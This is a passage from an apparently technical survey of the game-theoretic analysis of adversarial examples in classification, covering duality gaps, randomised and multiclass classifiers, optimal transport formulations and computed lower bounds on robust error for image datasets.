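With free moves, the level-set identity turns any randomised classifier into a region that is at least as good. A price breaks the identity. Let f be the probability of label 1, take a class-0 input x, and let d be the amount by which the adversary can raise f by moving x. Under the mass penalty, this input contributes

f(x) + max(0, d − λ)

to the payoff against the randomised classifier. Against the level sets of f, its average contribution is

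f(x) + (1 − λ) d.

The second expression is larger whenever d is strictly between 0 and 1. An adversary that knows the level set pays only when the move will succeed, but against the randomised classifier it must pay before learning the outcome. In the two-point example, d is 1/2 for both classes, and the two expressions give 0.3 and 0.4.

Pinot and colleagues use this effect to improve on any classifier, again except constant ones. They find the best attack on the classifier, find the classifier that best replies to that attack, and mix the two. Under the mass penalty, the mixture is better than the original classifier if the original's share exceeds both λ and 1 − λ.

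For the bell curves with a budget of 0.5 and a price of 0.2, the adversary's best attack on the threshold at 0 has a payoff of 0.279. The classifier's best reply to that attack swaps the labels on the intervals from −0.5 to 0 and from 0 to 0.5. If the classifier uses the threshold 90 per cent of the time and the swapped version 10 per cent, the adversary's best payoff falls to 0.254. Class-0 inputs between 0 and 0.5, which the threshold always gets wrong, are now classified correctly one time in ten. The swap also exposes class-0 inputs between −1 and −0.5 to attack, but moving them would produce an error only 10 per cent of the time, which is too little to justify the price of 0.2.

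Pinot and colleagues leave open whether the game has an equilibrium when both players randomise. Fan's theorem answers most of this question. For each class, the adversary chooses a joint distribution of original and moved inputs. These distributions form a convex compact set, and the cost is linear in them and lower semicontinuous under weak convergence. As in the game with free moves, we can let the classifier choose the probability of label 1 as a continuous function of the input. The theorem then gives a zero duality gap and an optimal attack, so approximate equilibria exist for every positive tolerance. This argument does not show that an optimal randomised classifier exists.

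### The image experiments of 2020

Pinot and colleagues also built such mixtures from neural networks. They trained one network adversarially, trained a second on adversarial examples against the first, and used the second for 20 per cent of predictions. On CIFAR-10, the mixture classified 55 per cent of images correctly under a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, compared with 42 per cent for a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were 40 and 26 per cent. The mixtures were two to three percentage points less accurate on clean images.

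Part of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the choice of the first network, which alone reached 46 per cent under attack. The theorem about penalized moves does not explain the rest, because the attack could move inputs without penalty up to a fixed limit. With unpenalized moves and two classes, a mixture can help only if the networks do not achieve the best decision region. The attack may also have been less effective against mixtures.

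This second explanation is a serious concern. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* notes that researchers defeated most of an earlier generation of defences by working around misleading gradients, including those caused by randomness, and calls for better ways to train randomised ensembles.

### Classifiers from a fixed family

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* studies a game in which moves again carry no penalty, but the classifier must come from a fixed family, such as networks with a given architecture. The classifier may draw its parameters at random, and the adversary may randomise by splitting the mass at a point among several destinations.

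The paper's motivating example is the earlier coin toss on the line, with class 0 at 0, class 1 split equally between −1 and 1, and a budget of 1. Suppose the classifier must choose between two rules, one assigning label 1 only below −1/2 and the other only above 1/2. Its lowest possible worst-case error is then 1, or 3/4 if it chooses the rule by tossing a fair coin.

The adversary can guarantee a risk of 3/4 too. It moves all of class 1 to 0, where both classifiers err, and sends half of class 0 to −1 and half to 1. Each classifier then errs on all of class 1 and half of class 0. The two random strategies form a mixed equilibrium, in which players may randomise. The adversary must randomise as well, because if it sent all of class 0 to 1, the classifier could reduce its risk to 1/2 by choosing the threshold at −1/2.

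| Classifier's options | Best guarantee for the classifier | Best guarantee for the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two thresholds | 1 | 3/4 |
| A random choice between them | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Any region | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Randomising over the restricted family closes the duality gap, but it does not make up for the regions the family lacks. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) describes the same effect when people alter their features to obtain a favourable label. In its example, each person who should receive the unfavourable label can game only one of two thresholds, so choosing between the thresholds with equal probability catches half of these people on average.

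### When each player has an optimal strategy

The general theorem in *Mixed Nash Equilibria* assumes that closed balls are compact and that the loss is bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. The duality gap is then zero and the adversary has an optimal attack. The classifier has an optimal mixture if the parameter set is also compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, so that it cannot jump up in a limit.

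These two continuity conditions conflict for the count of errors. To make the count upper semicontinuous in the input, the paper treats a score of exactly zero as an error for both classes. But a small change in the parameters can then turn a correct score into a zero, which makes the loss jump up.

Suppose class 0 is uniform on [0, 1], class 1 is at 0.5, the weights are equal and the budget is 0.1. The family consists of the scores x − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Class 1 is safe only if θ is below 0.4. Just below 0.4, the risk is (1.1 − θ)/2, which falls towards 0.35 as θ rises. At θ = 0.4, the adversary can move class 1 to a score of zero, and the risk jumps to 0.85. No threshold or mixture of thresholds attains 0.35, so the game has only approximate equilibria, even though the parameter set is compact.

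If the family of classifiers is finite, the risk is a continuous function of the mixing weights, so some mixture is optimal and an exact mixed equilibrium exists.

### Learning the mixture

For a finite family, *Mixed Nash Equilibria* gives an algorithm that starts with equal weights and repeats three steps:

1. Find a best attack on the current mixture.
2. Compute the loss of each classifier under that attack.
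3. Reduce the weights in proportion to these losses, then adjust them to be non-negative and add up to 1.

With L classifiers and losses of at most M, the best mixture found in T rounds is within 2M√(L/T) of the optimum, plus a term for inexact attacks. After 4,000 rounds with ten classifiers and the 0-1 loss (M = 1), the first term is 0.1.

Finding the best attack is the difficult step, because it is NP-hard in general to find the point that fools the most classifiers, even when they are linear. A second algorithm therefore replaces the worst point with an average over randomly sampled points that gives more weight to higher losses. This makes the problem smooth and convex in the mixing weights. Bringing the average closer to the true maximum reduces the smoothing error, but the paper's bound on the sampling error then grows exponentially.

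The paper's 2021 experiments include a two-dimensional version of the motivating example. Class 0 is a normal distribution around the origin, and class 1 is an equal mixture of normals around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The family consists of ten randomly generated linear classifiers. The best mixture had lower adversarial risk than the best single classifier once the budget exceeded 2.

On CIFAR-10, mixtures of two to four networks classified just over one percentage point more images correctly under attack than a single adversarially trained network, with no further loss of accuracy on clean images. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four. The evaluation used five restarts and a stronger family of attacks than the 2020 experiments. The networks also differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but they are not evidence that mixing alone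 brings gains as large as those reported in 2020.

### Attackers with less information or other interests

The classifier does not need to randomise if its strategies are scores that can be averaged and the payoff is a convex training loss. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to study an attacker who knows the target classifier's family but cannot see or query the target itself. The attacker trains a network to generate perturbations while a stand-in classifier from the family trains against it. If the family of scores is convex and the generator can produce every permitted attack, Fan's theorem gives a zero duality gap. All measurable functions form a convex family, as do linear functions of fixed features, but networks of a fixed architecture do not.

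For linear logistic regression with a separate budget for each feature, Bose and colleagues find a pure equilibrium in which the attack shifts every feature by the full budget towards the other class. They assume that the optimal classifier uses every feature. That assumption fails in the earlier example with a weak second feature, whose class means were 0.3 and −0.3, because the optimal classifier ignores that feature. The equilibrium attack shifts it by only 0.3 of the 0.5 budget, which is just enough to make it useless.

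Their attacks improved on earlier ones by a relative 29.9 per cent on average against undefended networks and 47.2 per cent against robust ones. They had to train the stand-in partly on clean data to get the most effective attacks. The equilibrium attack is designed for the best-defended member of the family, whereas most real targets have had ordinary training.

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, had earlier studied an attacker whose interests are not exactly opposed to the defender's. The attacker chooses one of finitely many patterns of behaviour. Each pattern brings a reward, which the attacker keeps even if caught, but detection brings a fixed penalty. The defender loses what the attacker gains, and also suffers a loss from false alarms on ordinary users, which does not matter to the attacker. The attacker cannot influence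 this second loss, so adding it to the attacker's payoff gives an equivalent zero-sum game with the same best replies.

Suppose two patterns bring an attacker rewards of 1 and 2. The attacker loses 2 if detected, and the defender loses 4 for each false alarm. Attackers and ordinary users are equally common, and ordinary users choose the high-reward pattern 10 per cent of the time. If the defender always flags that pattern, attackers switch to the other one and flagging only causes false alarms, but if the defender never flags it, attackers always use it. In equilibrium, the defender flags it half the time, which makes both patterns worth 1 to the attacker, and attackers use it 20 per cent of the time.

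Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender needs only classifiers that flag every pattern with a reward above some threshold. With n patterns, this leaves n + 1 classifiers out of as many as 2^n. The defender must usually still randomise among them, although the flagged sets are nested. The attacker has to give up reward to avoid detection, so its best pattern depends on the threshold. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) also obtains an optimal defence by randomising over threshold classifiers, and finds that the set of these classifiers is simple enough to make learning easier than in ordinary classification.

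### How the theorems fit together

The results that seem to contradict each other concern different games.

| Work | Classifier's strategies | Adversary's strategies | Payoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pydi and Jog | Any Borel region | Any movement within the budget, free | Error rate | Pure equilibrium in Euclidean space |
| Pinot and colleagues | Sign of any continuous score | One destination per input and class within the budget, at a price | Error rate minus price | No pure equilibrium if both classes have data everywhere and no constant label is optimal on clean data |
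| *Mixed Nash Equilibria* | Random draw from a fixed family | Any movement within the budget, free | Bounded loss, such as the error rate | Zero gap and an optimal attack; exact mixed equilibrium for finite families |
| Bose and colleagues | Any score from a convex family | Any movement within the budget, free | Convex training loss | Zero gap without randomised classifiers |
| Dritsoula and colleagues | Random draw from the classifiers on a finite set | Random choice of pattern, each with its own reward | Different for each player | Mixed equilibrium, usually no pure one |

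The first two rows differ less when the price is small. If the adversary pays λ per unit of mass moved, an optimal region and an optimal attack from the game with free moves form a λ-approximate equilibrium. The region is still a best reply to the attack, because the price does not depend on the classifier. The adversary can gain at most λ by changing its attack, since the old attack already causes the largest possible error rate against this region and the adversary pays at most λ for it. The duality gap in plain regions is therefore at most λ. For the bell curves, a price of 0.01 removes the exact equilibrium, but neither player can gain more than 0.01 by changing its old strategy.

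## More than two classes

With three or more classes, the game with deterministic classifiers can have a positive duality gap, even if the classifier may use any rule and the adversary moves inputs without penalty within its budget. The smallest example has three equally likely classes, each with all its data at a different corner of an equilateral triangle of side 1.9, and an adversary that can move each input by up to 1. Any two corners are less than 2 apart, so the balls of radius 1 around them overlap. But every point of the plane is more than 1.09 from at least one corner, so the three balls have no point in common.

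A deterministic classifier can protect only one corner, because protecting two would require giving their overlap both labels. Its risk is therefore at least 2/3, and always answering 1 achieves this minimum.

A randomised classifier can instead choose between the two classes with equal probability on each overlap, and give the rest of each ball the label of its own class. The adversary can then cause an error at most half the time, so the risk is 1/2. An adversary who moves first can also guarantee a risk of 1/2 by moving half of each class to a fixed point in each of the two overlaps it can reach. Each of these points then has equal mass from two classes, so any classifier errs on at least half of the mass there. The game therefore has a value of 1/2 with randomised classifiers, and a duality gap of 1/6 with deterministic ones.

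| Budget | Lowest risk, randomised | Lowest risk, deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.95 to just below 1.097 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1.097 or more | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The randomised classifier can toss a coin between two deterministic rules. The first gives each overlap the label of its clockwise corner, and the second gives it the label of the other corner. Each rule alone has an adversarial risk of 1, because it mislabels inputs from every corner in one of that corner's two overlaps. The two rules do this in different overlaps, so no single move makes both misclassify an input. The matching penny gap is 1/2 for every input, so the risk of the mixture is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

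### Odd cycles

For finite data, we can use the graph from the transport proof, in which an edge joins two inputs of different classes if the adversary can move both to the same point. A deterministic classifier can classify every input in a set correctly under attack only if no edge joins two of them. A randomised classifier gives each input a guaranteed probability of a correct answer under attack, and the probabilities for two inputs joined by an edge add up to at most 1.

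With two classes, every edge runs from one class to the other, so the graph is bipartite and, by the König–Egerváry theorem, fractional probabilities do no better than zeros and ones. With three or more classes, the graph can contain a triangle, which is not bipartite. Probabilities of 1/2 at all three corners satisfy every edge constraint and add up to 3/2, whereas zeros and ones allow a total of at most 1.

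Once there are three classes, the edges no longer describe the game completely. If three inputs of different classes can all reach a common point, the sum of all three probabilities must be at most 1. This is why the randomised classifier loses its advantage in the last row of the table.

The shape of the balls therefore matters. Under the maximum norm in the plane, balls are squares with parallel sides. If every two of these squares overlap, they all share a point, so three inputs cannot produce a gap, but five can. One example has a budget of 1 and equal masses at (0, 0), (2, 0), (3, 2), (1, 3) and (−1, 2), with classes 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The squares form a cycle in which each meets only the two next to it. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five inputs, so its lowest possible risk is 0.6. A classifier that assigns probability 1/2 to each of the two classes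 wherever two squares overlap has a risk of 0.5.

On a line, finite data never produce a gap, however many classes there are. With finite data, it is enough to consider randomised classifiers f whose label probabilities f_i are constant on each of finitely many intervals. We can build a mixture of deterministic rules with the same probabilities by going from left to right. Wherever f_i falls, we take the rules that adopted label i most recently and give them the labels whose probabilities rise. The share of rules that keep label i throughout any stretch of the line then equals the lowest value of f_i there. The adversary can move each input only within such a stretch, so the average risk of the rules equals the risk of f, and at least one rule is as good as f or better.

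### The generalised barycentre problem

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The multimarginal optimal transport formulation of adversarial multiclass classification*, develop a theory of the game for any number of classes K. A classifier assigns each input x probabilities f_1(x), ..., f_K(x) that add up to 1. Write m_i = w_i p_i for the mass of class i and m_i' for the same mass after an attack. The classifier's accuracy on the attacked data is

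Σ_i ∫ f_i dm_i',

and its error rate is 1 minus this.

Suppose the adversary moves first. The classifier's best reply is to choose, at each location, the class with the most mass there. Its accuracy is then the total mass of λ, the smallest measure that is at least as large as every m_i'. The adversary wants the attacked classes to overlap as much as possible, so that a small λ covers them all. It therefore has to

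minimise λ(whole space) + Σ_i C(m_i, m_i'), subject to λ ≥ m_i' for every i.

C is the cost of moving the mass. For a hard budget, C is 0 if the attack is permitted and infinite otherwise, but the theory also covers adversaries whose cost depends on distance.

García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycentre problem. An ordinary Wasserstein barycentre is a kind of average of several distributions that minimises the total cost of moving them onto it. Here the classes can have different masses, and each class, once moved, must fit under λ but need not fill it. With two classes and a hard budget, the smallest λ has mass 1 − M, where M is the largest mass we can match within the adversary's reach, which is the formula from the transport proof. In the triangle, λ has mass 1/6 in each overlap, for a total accuracy of 1/2.

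### Sorting the data into groups

We can divide λ into layers. Suppose the attacked classes 1, 2 and 3 have masses 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 at some location. The first 0.2 of λ covers all three classes, the next 0.3 covers classes 2 and 3, and the last 0.1 covers class 3 alone. Each layer is a group of equal masses from different classes, and the classifier classifies exactly one member of the group correctly.

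Tracing the layers back to the original inputs turns the adversary's problem into sorting all the data into groups. Each group has at most one input per class, and its members must all be able to reach a common point. The accuracy is the total mass of the groups, counting each group once, so the adversary tries to minimize this total. If there is a penalty for moving inputs, the adversary's total also includes the smallest penalty for bringing each group's members together.

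This is a multimarginal transport problem, which couples several distributions instead of two. It has a separate coupling for each of the 2^K − 1 non-empty sets of classes. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim combine these couplings into one by adding a ghost, an artificial input that fills the empty places in groups of fewer than K. The ghost is unnecessary with two classes. The new problem couples K identical distributions, each half data and half ghost. The cost of a K-tuple is the accuracy in a small game played on its real inputs, each with mass 1/K. Their main theorem is that the lowest total cost is half the accuracy in the original game. Finding an optimal attack thus reduces to solving games with at most K inputs and deciding how to combine them.

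The adversary does not always do best by forming the largest possible groups. Suppose the budget is 1, and three inputs, one from each of three classes, lie at distance 0.5 from the origin in evenly spaced directions. In each direction, another input lies at distance 2.4 and has a different class from the inner one. All six inputs have mass 1/6. If the adversary brings the three inner inputs together, each outer input is left in its own group, so there are four groups and the error is 1/3. If the adversary instead pairs each inner input with its outer neighbour, there are three groups and the error is 1/2. No attack can cause a larger error, because a classifier can label all three outer inputs correctly under any attack.

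The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of classes. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) keeps the computation manageable by leaving out the larger groups.

### How transport potentials become a classifier

To prove that the duality gap is zero, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim derive a classifier from the adversary's transport problem. Suppose first that the cost c(x, x') of moving from x to x' is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to changes in the two points. By Kantorovich's duality theorem, the cheapest way to fit class i under a given λ costs

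max [ ∫ φ_i dm_i − ∫ ψ_i dλ ],

subject to φ_i(x) − ψ_i(x') ≤ c(x, x') for all x and x', and ψ_i ≥ 0. The functions φ_i and ψ_i are called Kantorovich potentials.

Let B be the minimum in the barycentre problem. Sion's theorem provides potentials for which the best λ also minimises

ρ(whole space) + Σ_i [ ∫ φ_i dm_i − ∫ ψ_i dρ ]

over the measures ρ, with minimum B. Two comparisons then finish the proof:

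- **Adding mass to λ.** If the ψ_i added up to more than 1 at some location, extra mass there would lower the expression below its minimum. So they add up to at most 1 everywhere, and we can use them as label probabilities.
- **Setting ρ to zero.** This gives B ≤ Σ_i ∫ φ_i dm_i.

The potentials must satisfy φ_i(x) ≤ ψ_i(x') + c(x, x') for every destination x'. So wherever the adversary moves a class-i input from x, the probability of a correct answer plus the cost of the move is at least φ_i(x). The classifier ψ therefore guarantees at least B when it moves first. Since B is also the most it could get by moving second, the duality gap is zero.

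The cost for a hard budget is not Lipschitz, because it jumps from 0 to infinity. García Trillos and colleagues approximate it from below by Lipschitz costs and show that the adversary's optimal values converge, so the duality gap is still zero. Fan's theorem proves this more quickly, since continuous label probabilities can be averaged for any number of classes, but it does not give the link to transport.

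Neither argument shows that an optimal classifier exists for a hard budget. The 2022 paper explicitly does not claim that the best guarantee is attained, but it does offer a candidate classifier. Suppose the dual of the transport problem has a solution, which assigns each class-i input x a guaranteed probability g_i(x). At x', the candidate gives label i a probability equal to the largest g_i(x) among the class-i inputs within reach of x', or 0 if there are none. In the triangle, g_i is 1/2 at every corner, so each class gets probability 1/2 throughout its ball, and any leftover probability can go to any label.

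If this candidate is measurable, it forms an equilibrium with the optimal attack. It is always measurable when the data are finite or the cost is continuous. With infinite data and a hard budget, it may not be Borel measurable, because it involves taking the largest value over uncountably many balls. The same problem can arise when a Borel region is expanded.

### Three inputs in full

For three classes with one input each, García Trillos and colleagues work out equilibria explicitly. Let w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3.

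| Which balls meet | An optimal classifier | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each ball gets its own label | 0 |
| Only those of classes 1 and 2 | Label 1 on both balls, label 3 on the other | w2 |
| All three at a common point | Always answer 1 | 1 − w1 |
| Every pair, but no common point, and w1 ≥ 1/2 | Always answer 1 | 1 − w1 |
| Every pair, but no common point, and w1 < 1/2 | An even split on each overlap | 1/2 |

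Only the last case requires randomisation. The adversary must put equal masses of two classes in each overlap, since otherwise the classifier would choose the heavier class there. To do this, the adversary moves a mass of 1/2 − w from each of the two classes to their overlap, where w is the weight of the third class. For weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it moves 0.25 from each of classes 1 and 2 to their overlap, 0.15 from each of classes 1 and 3, and 0.10 from each of classes 2 and 3. The value is 0.5, while the best deterministic classifier has a risk of 0.6.

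If w1 exceeds 1/2, one of these masses would be negative, because there is more of class 1 than the other two classes can match. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the adversary moves all of classes 2 and 3 to meet class 1 and leaves 0.2 of class 1 where it is, which gives an error of 0.4. If it instead paired 0.05 of class 2 with 0.05 of class 3, less mass would meet class 1 and the error would fall to 0.35. The best attack therefore depends on the weights, even when the three locations stay the same.

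The list leaves out chains, in which one ball intersects both of the others but those two do not intersect each other. The graph is then bipartite, so a deterministic classifier is optimal. It allows errors on either the middle input or both end inputs, whichever has less total weight.

### An optimal classifier always exists

In their later paper on existence, García Trillos and colleagues prove that the game has an optimal Borel classifier and an optimal attack that form an equilibrium. The theorem covers any number of classes, hard budgets and a wide range of transport costs, in spaces whose closed balls are compact. They again approximate the cost by Lipschitz costs, for which the potentials give optimal classifiers f^n, and define f_i* as the pointwise limit superior of f_i^n. The limit superior of a sequence of Borel functions is Borel, so this avoids the difficulty with uncountably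 many balls.

The May 2023 version of the proof has a gap. It shows that each f_i* lies between 0 and 1, but not that they add up to at most 1. Because the f_i* are upper limits, their sum can exceed 1. For example, if at a given point the classifiers f^n alternate between choosing class 1 with certainty and choosing class 2 with certainty, both upper limits are 1 there, so their sum is 2.

We can avoid the problem by averaging the classifiers first and taking lower limits instead. For a hard budget, this gives a direct proof without potentials. Let f^1, f^2, ... be classifiers whose adversarial risks approach the optimum, and let g_i^n(x) be the infimum of f_i^n over the points within reach of x. Then f^n classifies a class-i input at x correctly with probability at least g_i^n(x), whichever of these points the adversary chooses.

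The functions g_i^n lie between 0 and 1, so by Mazur's lemma we can form weighted averages of later and later members of the sequence that converge at almost every input of every class. We then average the classifiers with the same weights.

Let f_i*(x') be the lower limit of the averaged probabilities of label i at x'. These probabilities sum to 1 across labels, so their lower limits sum to at most 1. Once we assign any leftover probability to label 1, f* is a Borel classifier.

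At every x' within reach of x, the averaged probability of label i is at least the averaged g_i^n(x), and this inequality still holds in the limit. So for almost every input x, f* guarantees label i a probability of at least the limit of the averaged g_i^n(x). The accuracies computed from these averages approach the optimum, so f* is optimal.

This extends the earlier construction of an adversarial Bayes classifier as the lower limit of a sequence of near-optimal regions. The proof does not require balls to be compact, so an optimal randomised classifier exists in every complete separable metric space, though an optimal attack may not.

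### Open balls and small changes in the data

The classifier constructed in the existence paper is optimal whether the adversary perturbs the distributions or moves each input within a closed ball. As with two classes, it is also optimal for open balls, except at countably many budgets.

For the triangle, open and closed balls give different values at two budgets. At 0.95, closed balls around two corners touch at the midpoint of the side between them, so the value is 1/2, but open balls do not meet and the value is 0. At 1.097, all three closed balls contain the centre of the triangle and the value is 2/3, while with open balls it is still 1/2.

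García Trillos and colleagues point out that Bungert and colleagues' construction of an optimal region for open balls is hard to extend beyond two classes, because adjusting each label probability separately can make the probabilities sum to more than 1. The averaging argument, however, covers open balls at every budget. With more than two classes, the adversarial risk still splits into clean error plus one total variation term per class.

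Small changes in the data can have as large an effect as small changes in the budget. Kim and Kwon measure distance in the plane by adding the coordinate differences, and put three equally likely classes at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With a budget of 1, the adversary can move all of them to the origin, so the value is 2/3. If the third class starts slightly farther to the left, its ball no longer meets either of the others, and the value falls to 1/3. Kim and Kwon also say that an optimal classifier for the original data must give each label probability 1/3 at the origin. This is incorrect, since always choosing label 1 also has risk 2/3.

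All these results are for the 0-1 loss, which counts errors. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim leave open the extension to training losses such as cross-entropy, and *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) studies lower bounds for more general losses.

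## Computing the value and playing the game in training

For a finite data set, the game reduces to matching or grouping inputs, and the solution gives the value, an optimal attack and an optimal classifier. Adversarial training instead adapts the network and the attack to each other in turn, and it may not reach an equilibrium even if one exists.

### The value for two classes of images

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the value for three sets of images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). From each set they took 2,000 training images of class 3 and 2,000 of class 7. They computed all four million distances between images of different classes, then used a standard assignment algorithm to find the largest matching among pairs at most 2 epsilon apart. If the matching contains 400 pairs, for example, the value is 400/4,000 = 0.1.

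When the budget limits how much each pixel can change, on a scale from 0 to 1, the classes are far apart. The game's value for the digits and the clothing was almost always 0 until the budget reached 0.5, which lets the adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey. For CIFAR-10, the value was 0 up to a budget of about 0.2, while the defences of the time had shown robustness only up to 0.1.

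With a Euclidean budget, the value rises more gradually. Bhagoji and colleagues compared it with the error of networks trained against projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes a small step to increase the loss and then returns to the permitted ball. Without an attack, these networks correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images and 97 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, their error exceeded the value, and training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. Yet the adversary needed a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible accuracy to chance. Overlap between the sampled classes therefore cannot explain why training failed at such a small budget on CIFAR-10.

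### Linear programmes for more classes

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, write the game with several classes as a linear programme. Each input v has mass p_v, and the unknown q_v is the probability of a correct answer that the classifier guarantees on v. The programme is to

maximise Σ_v p_v q_v, subject to q_v ≥ 0 and Σ_(v in e) q_v ≤ 1 for every group e.

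The groups are the same as in the multimarginal problem: the members of each group can all reach a common point. The value of the game is 1 minus the maximum, and the dual programme gives the attack.

To find the groups under the Euclidean norm, we need the radius of the smallest ball that contains a given set of points. Let D be the matrix of their squared distances and **1** a column of ones. The sphere through the points, centred in the flat space they span, has radius r with

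r² = 1 / (2 · **1**ᵀ D⁻¹ **1**).

For the equilateral triangle of side 1.9, this gives r = 1.097, the smallest budget at which all three balls meet. If the triangle is obtuse, the radius of the smallest ball containing its three corners depends only on the longest side. Under the maximum norm, checking each pair of inputs is enough to determine whether all the balls meet.

In the CIFAR-10 training set with a Euclidean budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four, but including them did not change the value computed from pairs alone. Leaving out groups removes constraints, which cannot lower the classifier's computed accuracy, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error.

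García Trillos and colleagues bound what this truncation loses. Suppose an optimal attack puts mass m_k on groups of size k, and we allow only groups of size at most L. The accuracy then rises by at most

Σ_(k > L) (k/L − 1) m_k,

because the adversary can divide each larger group evenly among its subgroups of size L. If three equally likely inputs can all meet, the optimal attack uses one group of mass 1/3. With pairs only, the accuracy rises from 1/3 to 1/2, exactly as much as the bound allows.

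Dai and colleagues also computed two bounds that take less computation. The first comes from solving the game for each pair of classes and combining the results. It is much looser, because it corresponds to a game in which the adversary must choose which two classes to confuse before seeing the image. The second is an upper bound on the value. It comes from a deterministic classifier, built by putting the images in a random order and protecting each one that comes before all the images it conflicts with. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4, the running times were as follows.

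| Bound | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Groups of up to two | 188 |
| Groups of up to three | 10,414 |
| Groups of up to four | More than 86,400 |
| Pairs of classes, combined | 328 |
| Upper bound from a random order | 192 |

The upper bound stayed close to the lower bounds until the budget reached about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. This upper bound comes from a deterministic classifier, so randomisation can hardly help on these data at smaller budgets. Finding the best deterministic classifier is still NP-hard in general, whereas the linear programme finds the best randomised one.

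García Trillos and colleagues obtained similar results in 2024 with 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, under both norms. Allowing groups of three barely changed the computed risk as long as the risk was below 0.3. In a smaller experiment with 50 images from each of four classes, they could solve the full problem, and using only pairs gave almost the same risk in that range.

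Their second algorithm, a version of Sinkhorn's method, adds an entropy term that spreads the mass over many groups. It then repeatedly picks the class whose masses are furthest from matching the data and rescales those masses. With n images per class and groups of up to three, its running time grows roughly as n³ at worst, compared with n⁹ for their linear programme. A smaller entropy term gives a more accurate value but makes the method slower and, below about 0.01, numerically unstable. A final correction makes the masses match the data exactly, so the result is a genuine attack and the error it forces is a valid lower bound.

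Genetic column generation, a 2025 method cited in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, avoids listing all the groups. Column generation solves the programme with a few groups, uses the resulting q_v to look for a group whose probabilities add up to more than 1, then adds that group and solves again.

### How far trained networks fall short

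Dai and colleagues compared the value of the game with the error of trained networks on three-class problems with 1,000 training images per class. At a budget for which the value was close to 0, TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, could not reduce the error much below 0.6 on the CIFAR-10 classes plane, bird and ship, where random guessing gives 0.667.

Poor generalisation cannot explain this shortfall, because the researchers measured both numbers on the training images. When the classes are more than 2 epsilon apart, some classifier makes no errors on the training images. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, 1. Removing the images that even the optimal classifier sometimes misclassifies did not help. At a budget of 3, the error over all the images was 0.64 with this removal and 0.57 without it.

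These figures date from 2023 or earlier, and defences have since improved. The defence that Frank cited in 2025 reached 71 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 against attacks with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, for each pixel value. At that budget, the value of the game for the 4,000 images of classes 3 and 7 is 0. The two results are only loosely comparable, because the 71 per cent is for ten classes and new images.

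### What a value near zero shows

A value of zero on a sample means only that no two sampled inputs from different classes are close enough for the adversary to bring them together. The underlying distributions may still overlap completely. Suppose both classes are uniform on the unit cube in 100 dimensions, with equal weights. No classifier can have an error below 1/2, even without an adversary. Suppose also that we draw 1,000 points from each class and the adversary can move each point a Euclidean distance of at most 1. The probability that two given points from different classes are within 2 of each other is at most the volume of a ball of radius 2, which is about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰. There are a million such pairs, so the value on the sample is 0 with probability above 99.9 per cent.

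The error is systematic because the expected sample value is at most the population value V. The sample value V_n is the lowest risk any classifier achieves on the sample. A fixed classifier's risk on a random sample equals its population risk on average, but a classifier chosen after seeing the sample can fit its chance features. The expected sample value also never decreases as the sample grows, because the value is a concave function of the data distribution and the empirical distribution of n + 1 points is the average of the empirical distributions of its n-point subsamples.

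A clearly positive sample value is more informative. Replacing one of the n inputs changes every classifier's risk by at most 1/n, so it changes V_n by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V ≥ V_n − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

This lower limit holds for a hard budget and any number of classes if the inputs are independent. The table applies it to Dai and colleagues' results for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7.

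| Euclidean budget | 1,000 training images per class | All training images | 1,000 test images per class | 95% lower limit from the first sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 0.077 | 0.065 |
| 3.5 | 0.228 | 0.259 | 0.218 | 0.206 |
| 4 | 0.408 | Not computed | 0.399 | 0.386 |

As expected, the value is larger on the full training set. At a budget of 3 or more, the digits themselves make some errors unavoidable. At a budget of 2, the values from small samples are consistent with any population value that no classifier has already ruled out.

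To bound V from above, we need a classifier with a proven error rate on new data. According to Dai and colleagues, the best certified classifiers of 2023 had an error of 0.44 on all ten MNIST digits at a budget of 2, and 0.6 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1. The sample values were at or near 0 in both cases. Up to sampling error, the population value is therefore between 0 and 0.44 for MNIST and between 0 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10. These results don't determine how much of the networks' error on new data is avoidable.

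### Central limit theorems for the value

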